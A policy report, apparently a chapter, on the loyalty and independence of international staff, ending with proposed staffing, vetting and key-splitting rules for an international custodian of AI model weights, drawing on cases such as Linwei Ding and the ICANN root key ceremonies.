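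Governments can also put pressure on senior officials who are not their nationals. In September 2021 outside investigators reported that World Bank staff had altered data to the benefit of China and Saudi Arabia in *Doing Business*, a ranking of countries' business regulations. Before the 2018 edition, Chinese officials had repeatedly brought up their country's ranking with the Bank's leaders. According to the investigators, Kristalina Georgieva, a Bulgarian who was then the Bank's chief executive, asked her team to look for changes in method that would keep China's score from falling. Georgieva disputed the findings, and the board of the International Monetary Fund, which she led by then, declared its full confidence in her. The allegations against her concerned the influence of a large member state that the Bank wanted to keep satisfied, not any service to Bulgaria.

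Accusations by a host state are harder to assess. In early 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States expelled a Russian member of the UN staff as an alleged intelligence operative. It did not disclose what the person had done, so outsiders cannot tell whether the expulsion was a response to espionage or mainly part of the wider break with Moscow. The charge is unproven but plausible, given the history of Soviet staff at the UN.

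### Surveys of seconded officials

Scandals are weak evidence of how ordinary staff behave, because officials who refuse to help an embassy rarely make the news. The Norwegian political scientist Jarle Trondal and his colleagues have studied national experts on loan to the European Commission, whose loyalty to the Commission one might expect to be weak. These experts normally stay for up to four years. Their employers at home continue to pay their salaries, while the Commission adds a daily allowance and directs their work.

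In *The Compound Machinery of Government* (2008), Trondal, Caspar van den Berg and Semin Suvarierol combined surveys with interviews of current and former experts. The experts mostly said they acted for their Commission department, their profession or the Commission as a whole. Their home governments had much less influence on how they made decisions. The researchers attributed this mainly to how the work was organised, since an expert who spends all day in a Commission unit on tasks it has set tends to adopt its point of view, even if somebody else pays the salary.

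The experts kept little of their European outlook after they went home, presumably because a new office shaped them in the same way. This is a reason for optimism about how seconded staff behave while they are in post, and it casts some doubt on the assumption that their behaviour depends entirely on who pays them. It is also a reason to worry about what they do with their knowledge later.

Liesbet Hooghe reached a related conclusion about permanent officials in *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization* (2005), which compared surveys of top Commission officials from 1996 and 2002. Support for supranational norms was fairly high, but the officials seemed to have brought much of it from their earlier careers and national politics. If she is right, recruitment matters more than time spent inside the organisation.

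In a 2016 study of two UN humanitarian agencies, reported by Tavadian, Valentina Mele, Simon Anderfuhren-Biget and Frédéric Varone found that an official's exposure to pressure depended less on rank than on closeness to the local environment. People who worked outside their own country gradually lost some of their national perspective. Local recruits were more vulnerable to patronage and political pressure, and even those in clerical jobs had access to information that governments valued.

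All of these studies rely heavily on what officials say about themselves. Self-reports are reasonable evidence of everyday habits, such as whom people consult and whose arguments they take seriously. But respondents know the approved answer, and those who had passed documents to a government would be the least likely to admit it. Tavadian notes that spies often do their official jobs well because the job is their cover, so a spy could truthfully tell a researcher that he followed the Commission's priorities in all his work.

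Even an honest and well-designed survey could also miss a small number of disloyal officials. If one official in a hundred secretly worked for a government, a random sample of 100 would include no such person about 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Averages are useful for judging whether a secretariat's policies lean towards particular states, but they are less useful for judging whether its secrets are safe, because a single leak can be enough to lose one.

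Researchers can look for favouritism in outcomes instead of relying on self-reports. In *Towards the Greater Good?* (2018), Kai Gehring and Stephan Schneider examined the EU's commissioners for agriculture, who were responsible for the largest fund in its budget. While one of its nationals held the post, a country's share of the whole budget rose on average by about one percentage point, or some 850 million euros a year. Commissioners take a formal oath of independence, but they are politicians whom governments nominate, so the result does not carry over directly to engineers or inspectors. A survey of commissioners would probably not have revealed the effect. However, the method works only where favouritism affects public figures such as budget shares, so it would usually miss leaks of documents.

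### Why governments seek posts and influence

Governments work hard to place their nationals in secretariats, which would be odd if staff became indifferent to their home countries. Michal Parizek's *Control, Soft Information, and the Politics of International Organizations Staffing* (2017) examines the national make-up of international secretariats, and its title names two explanations. States may want their nationals there to gain some control over what an organisation does. The organisation can also benefit from "soft information", the informal knowledge of a country's politics and administration that a national brings.

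An official's ties to the home government can help the organisation and can also give that government a source of information, and the two are difficult to separate in practice. An official who can telephone a former colleague in a ministry to find out why a report is late is useful to the organisation, but the former colleague can ask questions too. A government that wants its nationals in posts is therefore not necessarily planning to spy.

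Johannes Urpelainen's *Unilateral Influence on International Bureaucrats* (2012) formally models the problem that arises when states delegate work to officials whom each state can then try to influence by itself. A simple calculation, not taken from his model, shows why a general promise not to interfere is fragile. Suppose interference brings one state a benefit *b* and requires effort *c*, and the damage to the organisation, *L*, falls equally on all *n* members. If *b* is between *c* + *L*/*n* and *c* + *L*, the state gains from interfering even though the members as a group lose.

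Suppose one of 20 member states interferes, gaining 10 for an effort of 2 and causing damage of 40 that all members share equally. Its share of the damage is 2, so it comes out 6 ahead, while the group as a whole loses 32. Every member has the same incentive, so all of them can sincerely support the rule and still break it. A penalty would deter interference if its size multiplied by the chance of detection exceeded 6. That chance is small for a well-hidden leak, and Article 100 specifies no penalty for states.

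The calculation leaves out that states may respond by withdrawing. If members expect one another to interfere, they may give the organisation less authority or refuse to entrust it with anything valuable. A large state that gets much of the benefit from the organisation would then have a reason to restrain itself, though a weaker one if it expects never to be caught.

### Limits on length of service

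Some organisations try to prevent staff from becoming entrenched by limiting how long they can serve. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants and has verified the destruction of declared stockpiles, calls itself a non-career organisation. Since 2003 it has normally limited professional staff, including inspectors, to seven years of service. Member states have allowed exceptions when the OPCW risked losing scarce expertise. The IAEA usually gives professional staff a first contract of three years and lets them stay for up to seven, though it keeps some for longer.

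A limit on length of service helps keep staff independent. No official can control an important file for decades, and no government can count on having the same friend in office for a generation. An intelligence service that has recruited an inspector will lose that source within a few years. The limit also brings in people with recent technical experience, which matters in fields that change quickly.

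The same rule means that every official will eventually need another job. Chemical weapons specialists and enrichment engineers have few possible employers, and many of those are governments, their contractors or state laboratories. An inspector in the sixth year at the OPCW may need a reference from a ministry whose plant is on the inspection list. The organisation pays the inspector, who has no formal post to return to, but the pressure resembles that on a seconded official. It may be greater, because a secondee has a job waiting.

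Turnover also gives member states more chances to nominate staff. An organisation with 210 posts and a seven-year limit has to replace about 30 people a year if everyone serves the full term, compared with about eight if careers last 25 years. After 14 years under the seven-year limit, there would be 420 former staff, twice as many as were still employed. All of them would remain under a duty of secrecy, but the organisation would no longer supervise their work or pay their salaries.

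Tavadian recommends moving officials regularly between duty stations and cutting their links with national services before they join. Rotation reduces local attachments without sending people home, and it fits the finding that staff abroad become less national in outlook. It suits a large agency with offices in many countries better than a small technical body with one or two sites. Cutting the links is also difficult, because an official can resign from a ministry and still hope to work there again.

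## Staffing rules for an international custodian of AI weights

On 2 June 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, gave NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency and other European organisations access to Claude Mythos 5, a model that can find dangerous flaws in software. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off every foreign national. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models for everyone because it could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones. The department lifted the order on 1 July, and its stated reason for imposing it had proved overstated, according to *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026).

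States that depend on foreign models might want a custodian for this reason. The supplier would deposit a copy of the weights with the custodian. If the supplier cut off the custodian's members in breach of the agreement, the custodian would give them the copy or run the model for them. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly recommend that governments store the weights of a fallback model at home, because a supplier state can close an online service within days. They note that the developer of Kimi K3, a large model, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. A custodian would therefore need its own data centre or members that had one.

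Openly published models are a cheaper alternative, and nobody can withdraw a copy that a state already holds. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, wants development banks to fund them as public goods. Open models do not yet match the best closed models at some tasks that matter to governments. In a British and American test of July 2026, Kimi K3, whose developer was about to publish its weights, did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 software flaws, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of about 20. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* says that countries with open models may still want assured access to the most advanced systems for a few special purposes.

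### What the proposals say about staff

*International AI Institutions* reviews 49 proposals for new international AI bodies and sorts them into seven types, including joint research and distributing access. Custody of weights is not a separate type, though several later proposals touch on it.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists the Multinational AGI Consortium, one of the most ambitious early ideas, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. The consortium would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, so it would hold the most valuable weights.

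In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that the United States and its allies train the largest models together in heavily guarded facilities. In his discussion of national regulation, he notes that no AI company had reached the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal insiders. He writes that companies may need help from their own state's intelligence agencies to resist a foreign state. An international custodian that asked one member state's agency for such help would alarm the other members.

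*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of mid-sized economies with guaranteed access to its own models. The founding members would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. The paper sets no rule on the loyalty of staff, and expects leading researchers to join "in the service of their homelands and of humanity". Countries that trust one another could accept that as a recruiting slogan, but it would suit a custodian that had to satisfy rivals poorly, because the oaths of the League and the IAEA were meant to exclude service to a homeland.

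The most detailed plan for the weights is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author presents as unfinished. Nine founding countries would each receive part of the encrypted weights, and two thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and half of the computing power. The draft treaty would let members forbid the AI to be loyal to any single country or person, but it does not cover the loyalty of the staff. Most of the engineers would presumably work for the contractor that developed the model, and the three candidates Forethought names are all American-owned.

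*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement to halt the most dangerous AI development. The United States and China would each keep checking the other's compliance by their own means as well as through a shared technical body, so neither would have to rely wholly on international staff. This works for checking compliance but not for custody, because states that each had their own copy of the weights would not need a custodian.

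### Why custody is less forgiving than inspection

An engineer working for the custodian could leak all of a model's weights at once, whereas an inspector who leaks usually reveals only partial information, such as the date of a visit or the layout of a plant. Kimi K3 consists of 2.8 trillion numbers. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive and could be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over six hours.

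If a staff member copied the weights, the custodian might never find out, because the originals would still be there. A computer log may record the copying, but an administrator with enough access to copy the weights may also be able to edit the log. The loss would also be permanent, because no one can prove a thief has deleted every copy. The harm shrinks as newer models overtake the stolen one, but a custodian that did its job would keep receiving newer models, which could also be stolen.

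A supplier state might also want its nationals on the staff to prevent the weights from being released. If its government had just cut off other members, it would benefit from an engineer who found technical reasons to delay the release, or who had quietly replaced the deposited copy with a damaged one. A custodian therefore has to worry about staff who obstruct a release on their government's instructions, as well as staff who leak the weights.

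### The Ding case

The best-documented theft of AI secrets by an employee happened at Google. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 he spent almost a year uploading confidential files to a personal account, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train AI models, so the case did not concern model weights themselves. Prosecutors put the number of files at more than 500 at one stage and more than 1,000 at another, and Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) relays a figure of about 14,000 pages.

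While still at Google, Ding negotiated with one Chinese technology company and founded another, and prosecutors said he told Google about neither. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors also said he had an intern use his identity card so that he would appear to be in the office while he was in China. According to the original indictment, he pasted material into a note-taking program on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDF files before uploading them. Google discovered the uploads only after it learned in late December 2023, 19 months after the first upload, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up.

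In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). On 20 August the judge threw out part of the conviction because he found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended, while he was taking the files, that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of up to six months. Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution (Business Today, *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret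 theft*). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

The surviving convictions do not depend on any instruction from a home state, and Ding may just have wanted to get rich. A rule against taking instructions would not have covered him. The case also shows how hard it is to connect a thief to a government, even for prosecutors who can seize computers and question witnesses under oath. A custodian would do better to punish unauthorised copying regardless of motive, and to treat an undisclosed outside job as a serious offence.

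Ding's lawyers argued that many employees and contractors could open the documents he took. The jury rejected this as a defence, but such broad access is a weakness that a custodian could avoid. A company has to let engineers use its technology every day, while a custodian could keep weights offline for months and give very few people access to them.

### Pay, contracts and lent technicians

UNSCOM's inspectors stayed on their governments' payrolls, and Soviet officials at the UN had to give much of their salaries to the Soviet government. A custodian could require staff to resign from government service before they join, and pay their salary, pension and health insurance itself. It would forbid them to accept extra pay from any government, including pay promised for later, and ask them to declare their income and outside interests every year.

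The custodian would also have to pay well. UN salaries follow those of the best-paid national civil service, and leading AI companies offer engineers far more. If the custodian kept to the UN scale, member states might offer to make up the difference, or good candidates might apply only when a government encouraged them to. Even a generous salary would not stop a committed spy or rule out bribery, as the case of Manfred Koenig at NATO suggests.

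A ban on technicians lent by governments would address the risk of spying through equipment, as reportedly happened with the antennas in UNSCOM's camera relays. The custodian would employ its own engineers and buy equipment to a written specification. A second engineer of another nationality would open each device and compare it with the specification before anyone connected it.

A new model poses a difficulty because, at first, only the developer's engineers will know how to load it, run it and tell whether the copy is complete. The custodian could treat them as visitors who work under escort on machines with no outside connection, and who leave once its own staff can repeat the procedure. The custodian would still depend on foreign equipment. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the chips their partnership needs are, in practice, American. An intelligence service that could not send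 a technician might try to tamper with a chip or a network card, and few engineers anywhere could find the change.

### Nationality and length of service

A cap on the share of posts held by nationals of any one state would guard against a reliance on English-speaking countries like UNSCOM's. Unlike a quota, a cap gives no state a right to a post, so governments have less reason to regard particular jobs as theirs. Separate caps for the most sensitive teams would matter more than a cap for the whole staff. If Americans made up 10 per cent of the staff but filled every post in the team that maintained the vault, the overall share would not reassure China.

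A cap may exclude the best candidates. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers came from, or worked in, countries other than the United States and China. That suggests a wide pool, but the figure includes people who moved to America long ago, and frequently cited researchers may know little about guarding a data centre. Caps also don't account for alliances. Five of Forethought's nine founding members belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A team with one person from each of the five would satisfy any national cap. The custodian could also cap groups of allies, although members would argue about who belonged to which group. People with two passports should count towards both states' limits.

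Contract length is a harder choice, because staff on short contracts may need a government's help to find their next job. A custodian could offer each person a single long, non-renewable contract, so that nobody would need a government's support for an extension. It could then bar former staff from working for any government, intelligence service or government contractor for two years, and pay them during that period.

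With 100 posts and seven-year contracts, about 14 people would leave each year, and about 29 would be on this paid leave at any time. That would add more than a quarter to the salary bill. Two years is also a long absence from a field that changes as fast as AI, so the rule might put off ambitious engineers. Since large AI companies sell to governments, a strict ban on working for government contractors would exclude most of the jobs these engineers might want. And a home state that wanted a former employee's help could pay for it secretly.

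Career posts that last until retirement would avoid much of this. Fewer people would leave, and colleagues would get to know one another well enough to notice odd behaviour. But an intelligence service that recruited one official could have a source for decades. Long careers with regular changes of duty are probably the better choice for a small custodian, because everyone who leaves takes with them knowledge of how it protects the weights. The custodian can also move someone from the vault to another team without dismissing them.

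### Secrecy after employment and the duty to report

UNSCOM's written promise of secrecy did not stop home governments from debriefing staff. A custodian's employment contracts could expressly bar former employees from telling any government about the work, whether from documents or from memory. Member states would promise in the treaty not to ask. This would close the gap that Article 100(2) of the UN Charter leaves for debriefings.

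The custodian could not stop home states from questioning its former staff, and should expect them to do so sooner or later. A debriefing would do it less harm than it did UNSCOM, because nobody can memorise the trillions of numbers in a model's weights. A former engineer could still describe the locks, the routines and the colleagues with money troubles. The custodian can make some of this information out of date by changing codes, procedures and assignments whenever someone leaves.

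Serving staff should also have to report any approach by an intelligence service and any government request for unpublished information. They could report within a day or two to an officer of a different nationality, so that warnings did not stay among compatriots, as they apparently did among Hungarian officials in Brussels. Someone who reported promptly would face no penalty, even if they had already answered a harmless question or accepted a lunch, but failing to report would be grounds for dismissal. The custodian could also publish the number of approaches by each government every year, which would put some pressure on states without exposing individuals.

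Staff whom an intelligence service has recruited will not report it. Others may stay silent because they fear that their home government will learn of the report, particularly if a compatriot works in the security office. Diplomats ask international staff for information all the time, so a rule that covered every question at a reception would produce too many reports to read. The rule would have to concentrate on repeated contact, gifts, threats and questions about security.

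### Relatives at home

A government can pressure an official through a parent or a brother. In the late 1980s Romania prevented Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian who was writing a report on human rights for a UN body, from travelling to present it. He complained that he and his family were under strong pressure. In 1989 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that a UN expert's immunities also apply against the expert's own state. The opinion did not extend those immunities to his relatives.

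The UN's 1946 convention on immunities exempts officials' spouses and dependent relatives from immigration restrictions in the host country and entitles them to help getting home in a crisis. A custodian's host state could go further and promise residence to parents, siblings and adult children, with the right to stay after the job ended. The custodian could set aside money to move them at short notice, and the treaty could make it a breach for a state to arrest a relative in order to influence an employee.

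None of this helps relatives who cannot leave. A home state can refuse them passports, and it may treat an application to emigrate as a sign of disloyalty. No offer can cover every cousin or old friend either. The most useful protection may be to take employees who report a threat off sensitive work at once, on full pay and with no mark on their record. They could then truthfully tell whoever was threatening them that they no longer had access. A government might exploit this to get an honest employee removed from guarding the weights, but that would do less harm than the theft of a copy.

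### Penalties for staff and for states

Staff who copied weights would lose their jobs, but dismissal is a light penalty for an offence that could make them rich. A custodian could defer part of each salary for several years and cancel the payment if the employee broke the rules. The treaty could also require every member to make unauthorised copying a crime and to prosecute or extradite suspects found on its territory, as treaties on aircraft hijacking do for hijackers. But many states refuse to extradite their own nationals, and a government that had ordered the theft would not want to hold an honest trial.

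Immunity should not protect an official who steals weights. A suspect may still claim it, however, and a director may hesitate to waive it for fear of upsetting a powerful member state. The treaty could oblige the custodian to waive immunity whenever a panel of judges found good grounds to suspect unauthorised copying. But a home state could fabricate a charge against an official who had refused to help it. The panel should therefore examine the evidence itself, and allow a waiver only for a trial in a state that has not previously employed the suspect and does not stand to gain from a conviction.

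Penalties for states would fill the largest gap in the existing treaties. If a state gains 6 from interfering, as in the earlier example, and has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed 60 to deter it. Suspending access to the custodian's copy of the weights would do little to punish a state that has just stolen them or the state that supplied them, because both would still have the weights. Each member could instead pay a large deposit on joining and lose it if the panel found that it had interfered. Members could also shut an offender out of future models or raise tariffs on its exports.

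Any such penalty requires proof, and the custodian could not search the files of a secret service. If it demanded a criminal court's standard of proof, it would probably never punish a state, but with a lower standard it might punish an innocent state, perhaps because a rival had planted the evidence. It seems more realistic to let the custodian move a state's nationals away from the vault on strong suspicion, but to require proof before the state forfeits its deposit.

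### Vetting without a security service

NATO and the EU leave most vetting to their member states. At NATO, staff who handle classified documents need a clearance from their own country, whose national security authority investigates them and judges their loyalty, trustworthiness and reliability. Under the EU Council's 2013 security rules, the home country's authority investigates and the Council's secretariat then decides whether to authorise access, but the secretariat cannot grant it if the authority declines to vouch for the person. Staff with access to top-secret material need a new check at least every five years.

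Security clearance by an employee's home state suits organisations whose members mainly fear outsiders. A NATO country wants to know whether its nationals are working for Russia, and its own security service is a sensible body to ask. A custodian has to know whether the employee is working for the home state, so that state's security service is the last organisation it should rely on. The service could easily clear its own officer. It could also withdraw the clearance of an honest employee who had refused a request, ending that person's career at the custodian without giving a reason. Even a slow clearance can be enough, as William Hinton's case showed.

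Home-state vetting is also only as reliable as the weakest national authority. Herman Simm, who had run Estonia's authority and overseen other people's clearances, had presumably passed every check himself, but he sold NATO secrets to Russia. An Estonian court sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison in 2009.

| Who does the vetting | What they can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The home state | Police, tax and intelligence records at home | Can approve its own agent or remove an honest employee |
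| The host state | Conduct and contacts in the host country | Gains a hold over staff of every nationality |
| Several member states | Sometimes, the identity of one another's agents | May withhold the evidence or use objections to keep rivals out |
| The custodian itself | Finances, past employers, public records, interviews | Has no access to secret files |

The custodian should ask several member states for objections to a candidate, because a rival service is more likely than the home state to expose an intelligence officer. But a right of veto would invite the kind of blanket refusals that Iran used against IAEA inspectors from particular countries. If the United States and China could each reject the other's candidates, neither would have anyone on the staff. An objection should therefore count only if the state shows its evidence to the custodian, much as Hammarskjöld required for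 dismissals. Intelligence services will often keep silent rather than reveal a source, so some agents will still be hired.

That leaves most of the vetting to the custodian's own office. It could interview former colleagues, examine bank statements with the candidate's consent, search company registers and repeat these checks every year. Such checks might have found Ding's Chinese start-up earlier than Google did. But they would not reveal a well-prepared agent with a clean history, and there would be fewer records to check for staff from poorer or more secretive countries.

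Some invented figures illustrate the limits of any vetting. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 candidates are agents, and that the vetting office detects 80 per cent of agents but wrongly suspects 5 per cent of everyone else. It would stop four agents and let one through. It would also suspect about 50 innocent people, so more than nine in ten of those flagged would be loyal. If it suspected certain nationalities more readily, it would turn away many honest people from those countries, and their governments would have reason to call the custodian biased. Vetting is worth doing, but the custodian has to assume that it will sometimes hire an agent.

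### Laws that compel assistance

An employee with no wish to spy may still face a legal order to help an intelligence service. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is the broadest example. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to ask for that help. Lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends to citizens abroad, and the law also requires agencies to respect people's rights. But an engineer with parents in China would probably not want to test those limits by refusing a request.

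The United States places no such general duty on its citizens, but it can compel particular people to help with surveillance. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, a special court can order a "landlord, custodian, or other specified person" to help the government carry out secret surveillance. Under Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, the government can direct communications companies to help it collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. Congress widened the range of companies in 2024. This power lapses unless Congress renews it, but while it is in force, the government could direct a company that provided the custodian's data centre or network to help.

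In Britain, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets the authorities demand the key to encrypted material that they have lawfully obtained or are likely to obtain. Anyone who refuses can go to prison for up to two years, or five in a national security case. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can, with a judge's approval, issue a notice requiring a telecommunications company to maintain a means of access to its customers' data. The company may not reveal the notice without permission. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for online backups from British users after newspapers reported that it had received such a notice.

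The American and British powers mostly involve a judge and a named target, while an individual in China would have much less chance of challenging a request in court. A custodian would face a similar problem under all three countries' laws, because its employee or contractor might have to help a government and conceal it. An honest employee would then have to commit an offence at home by reporting the approach or break the custodian's rules by not reporting it.

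Export controls could also undo the custodian's nationality caps, without the supplier state having to approach anyone on the staff. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the American order of June 2026 covered foreign nationals living in the United States as well as people abroad. A similar order against a custodian on American soil could make it illegal for most of its engineers to handle the weights, leaving only the Americans on its staff in control of the vault.

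The founding treaty could solve part of this problem by declaring weights and keys to be archives of the custodian, which national authorities may not search or seize, and by exempting staff and contractors from any government order that concerns their work. Members would have to change their laws to match, and their intelligence services would probably resist. A government could still issue a secret order in breach of the treaty, and a frightened employee might obey. The custodian's safest course is to ensure that no employee can carry out such an order alone.

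## Dividing access to the weights among staff of different nationalities

Vetting and contracts can make disloyal staff rarer, but a custodian can never be sure it has none. It can assume that some of its staff serve their home states, and divide the work so that nationals of any one state cannot reach the weights without help from colleagues of other nationalities. Armies, nuclear inspectors and the organisation that secures the internet's address system already work this way.

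### Two people for one weapon

American nuclear crews follow the two-person concept, or two-man rule. According to *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013), it ensures that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a weapon. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that in missile silos, two people have to turn keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both in time. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* defines the concept to also cover crucial assets other than nuclear explosives.

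The second person has to be able to check the first. Under the U.S. Air Force rules, both must have passed a reliability programme, know the safety requirements of the task and be able to spot a wrong act promptly. Crews must report a violation whenever one person alone has had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if nothing happened. The reporting rule would suit a custodian of model weights well, because an hour that one administrator spent alone at a vault terminal may be the only sign of a theft.

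A U.S. Department of Defense directive also keeps people with "Sigma 14" access out of two-person teams that could reach a weapon. Sigma 14 covers secrets about how someone might set off a weapon without authorization. A custodian could likewise bar the engineers who design the vault's protections from the team that opens it.

But both members of an American crew serve the same government. The rule protects against a thief or someone who has lost his mind, but not against an order from Washington for both to turn their keys. A custodian would have to pair people whose governments are unlikely to cooperate. It would also need a narrower emergency exception than the Air Force's, which lets crews break the rule when there is an immediate threat to people or to a weapon's security. Somebody could start a fire at a custodian to create such a threat, so one person alone should be able to shut the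 machines down in an emergency but never to open the vault.

### Rivals who inspect each other

Brazil and Argentina, which both had secretive nuclear programmes in the 1980s, use their inspectors' national loyalty. Their joint agency for nuclear accounting, ABACC, sends Brazilians to inspect Argentine sites and Argentines to inspect Brazilian ones. It lists 77 facilities, 51 of them in Argentina. In 2009 Brazilians made 58 visits and Argentines made 60, according to the news agency IPS.

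The inspections began before the agency existed. A participant recalls in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session* that the two national nuclear commissions at first planned to inspect each other directly. They exchanged lists of facilities and material in January 1991 and started inspecting before their governments signed the treaty that July.

An Argentine inspector who secretly works for Buenos Aires has a strong motive to report missing uranium in Brazil. He might steal industrial secrets or exaggerate what he found, but he is unlikely to cover up for Brazil. The two governments could still agree to overlook each other's cheating, and the IAEA's part in the inspections guards against that. ABACC's Argentine secretary told IPS that the arrangement could help in the Middle East, in Korea and between India and Pakistan. It has not been adopted in any of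 these places, and Brazil and Argentina were already on much better terms when they began.

Crossed checking, in which staff inspect material from a rival country, would suit a custodian's audits. A Chinese engineer could examine American equipment, for example, or test whether an American company had deposited a complete copy of its model. Crossed checking would not suit guard duty, because the rival's engineer might also want to steal the model. Guarding the weights requires staff of several nationalities to act together.

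### The internet's root key

Since 2010, people from around the world have met several times a year to use a key that much of the internet relies on. The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has forged these addresses, and the chain of signatures ends in a single root key. ICANN, the American non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, keeps this key at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California.

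At each site the key is kept in a hardware security module, a device that can sign data without revealing the key. IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root, requires three of seven officers to take part in activating the module (*Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy*, 2025). The officers may not be affiliated with ICANN, its operating subsidiary or Verisign, the American company that also helps to run the root. The three taking part must stay while the module is active.

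Slides from RIPE (2020), a forum of European network operators, describe the physical arrangement. Each officer's smart card stays on site in a deposit box inside a safe, and the officer takes the box's mechanical key home. The module is in another safe with vibration sensors, and two designated people have to open the room together. All the cards have the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA prints in its public policy, so the security depends on who can physically get to the cards.

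Seven other people hold shares of a key that protects the backups, and any five of them can restore that key. They must prove every year that they still have their shares. If the operator loses track of a card or backup device while distributing a new key, it must treat the new key as compromised and never use it.

ICANN replaced the root key itself on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry, relays ICANN's statement that the change went as planned, although it had received reports that some systems were affected. The next ceremony took place in Culpeper on 12 November. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) publishes the script, the computer logs, footage from three cameras and the signing computer's operating system so that outsiders can check what happened.

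As of November 2026, IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists officers from seven countries at each site. Those at Culpeper come from Australia, Sweden, the Czech Republic, the United States, Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka. No rule requires this. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* asks for geographic diversity but doesn't cap the number of officers from one country. IANA also publishes each officer's country of residence, which may differ from their country of citizenship.

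In 2020 three of the seven Culpeper officers lived in the United States, enough to activate the key. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020), written when the pandemic stopped international travel, proposed holding the ceremony with those three if the others could not travel. If that failed, ICANN's staff would hold one alone, which the sites "were expressly designed to allow" after a disaster. Staff would need either the officers' keys or a drill to open the boxes holding their cards. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that using the cards without their holders would "shatter confidence" in the system. According to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020), ICANN eventually moved the ceremony to El Segundo, and four officers sent their keys to staff members who stood in for them.

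ICANN had a strong reason to do this, because without new signatures parts of the internet would have started to fail in July. But the episode shows that the officers cannot really stop ICANN, though as witnesses they would make misuse easy to notice. Both sites are also in the United States, so the American government could in principle do what ICANN's staff had planned. A proposal from 2008, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, would have given shares of the root key to several organisations. A custodian of AI weights would be safer with that design, in which no single building contains enough shares to restore the key.

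### How to split a key

A custodian would first encrypt the weights, which makes them unreadable to anyone without the key. A typical key is 256 bits long, so it is much easier to divide among officers than terabytes of weights.

Simply cutting the key into nine pieces would work badly. Each piece would have 28 or 29 bits, and a thief with eight of them could find the ninth by trying a few hundred million combinations, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. Losing a single piece would also lock the other holders out of the weights.

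The Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method, a threshold scheme, in 1979. For example, the key might be the number 7, which any two officers should be able to restore. The person setting up the scheme draws a straight line that meets the vertical axis at 7 and chooses its slope at random, say 3, which gives *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The first officer gets the point (1, 10), the second gets (2, 13) and the third gets (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, and therefore the key. One point doesn't reveal the key, because lines through (1, 10) can meet the axis at any height.

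To require five officers, the custodian uses a curve with four random coefficients instead of one:

*y* = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴

Here *s* is the key, and each of nine officers gets one point on the curve. Any five points determine the curve, but four are compatible with every possible *s*. Real systems calculate only with remainders after division by a large prime number. Every possible key is then exactly as likely as before to a thief with four points, so more computing power would not help.

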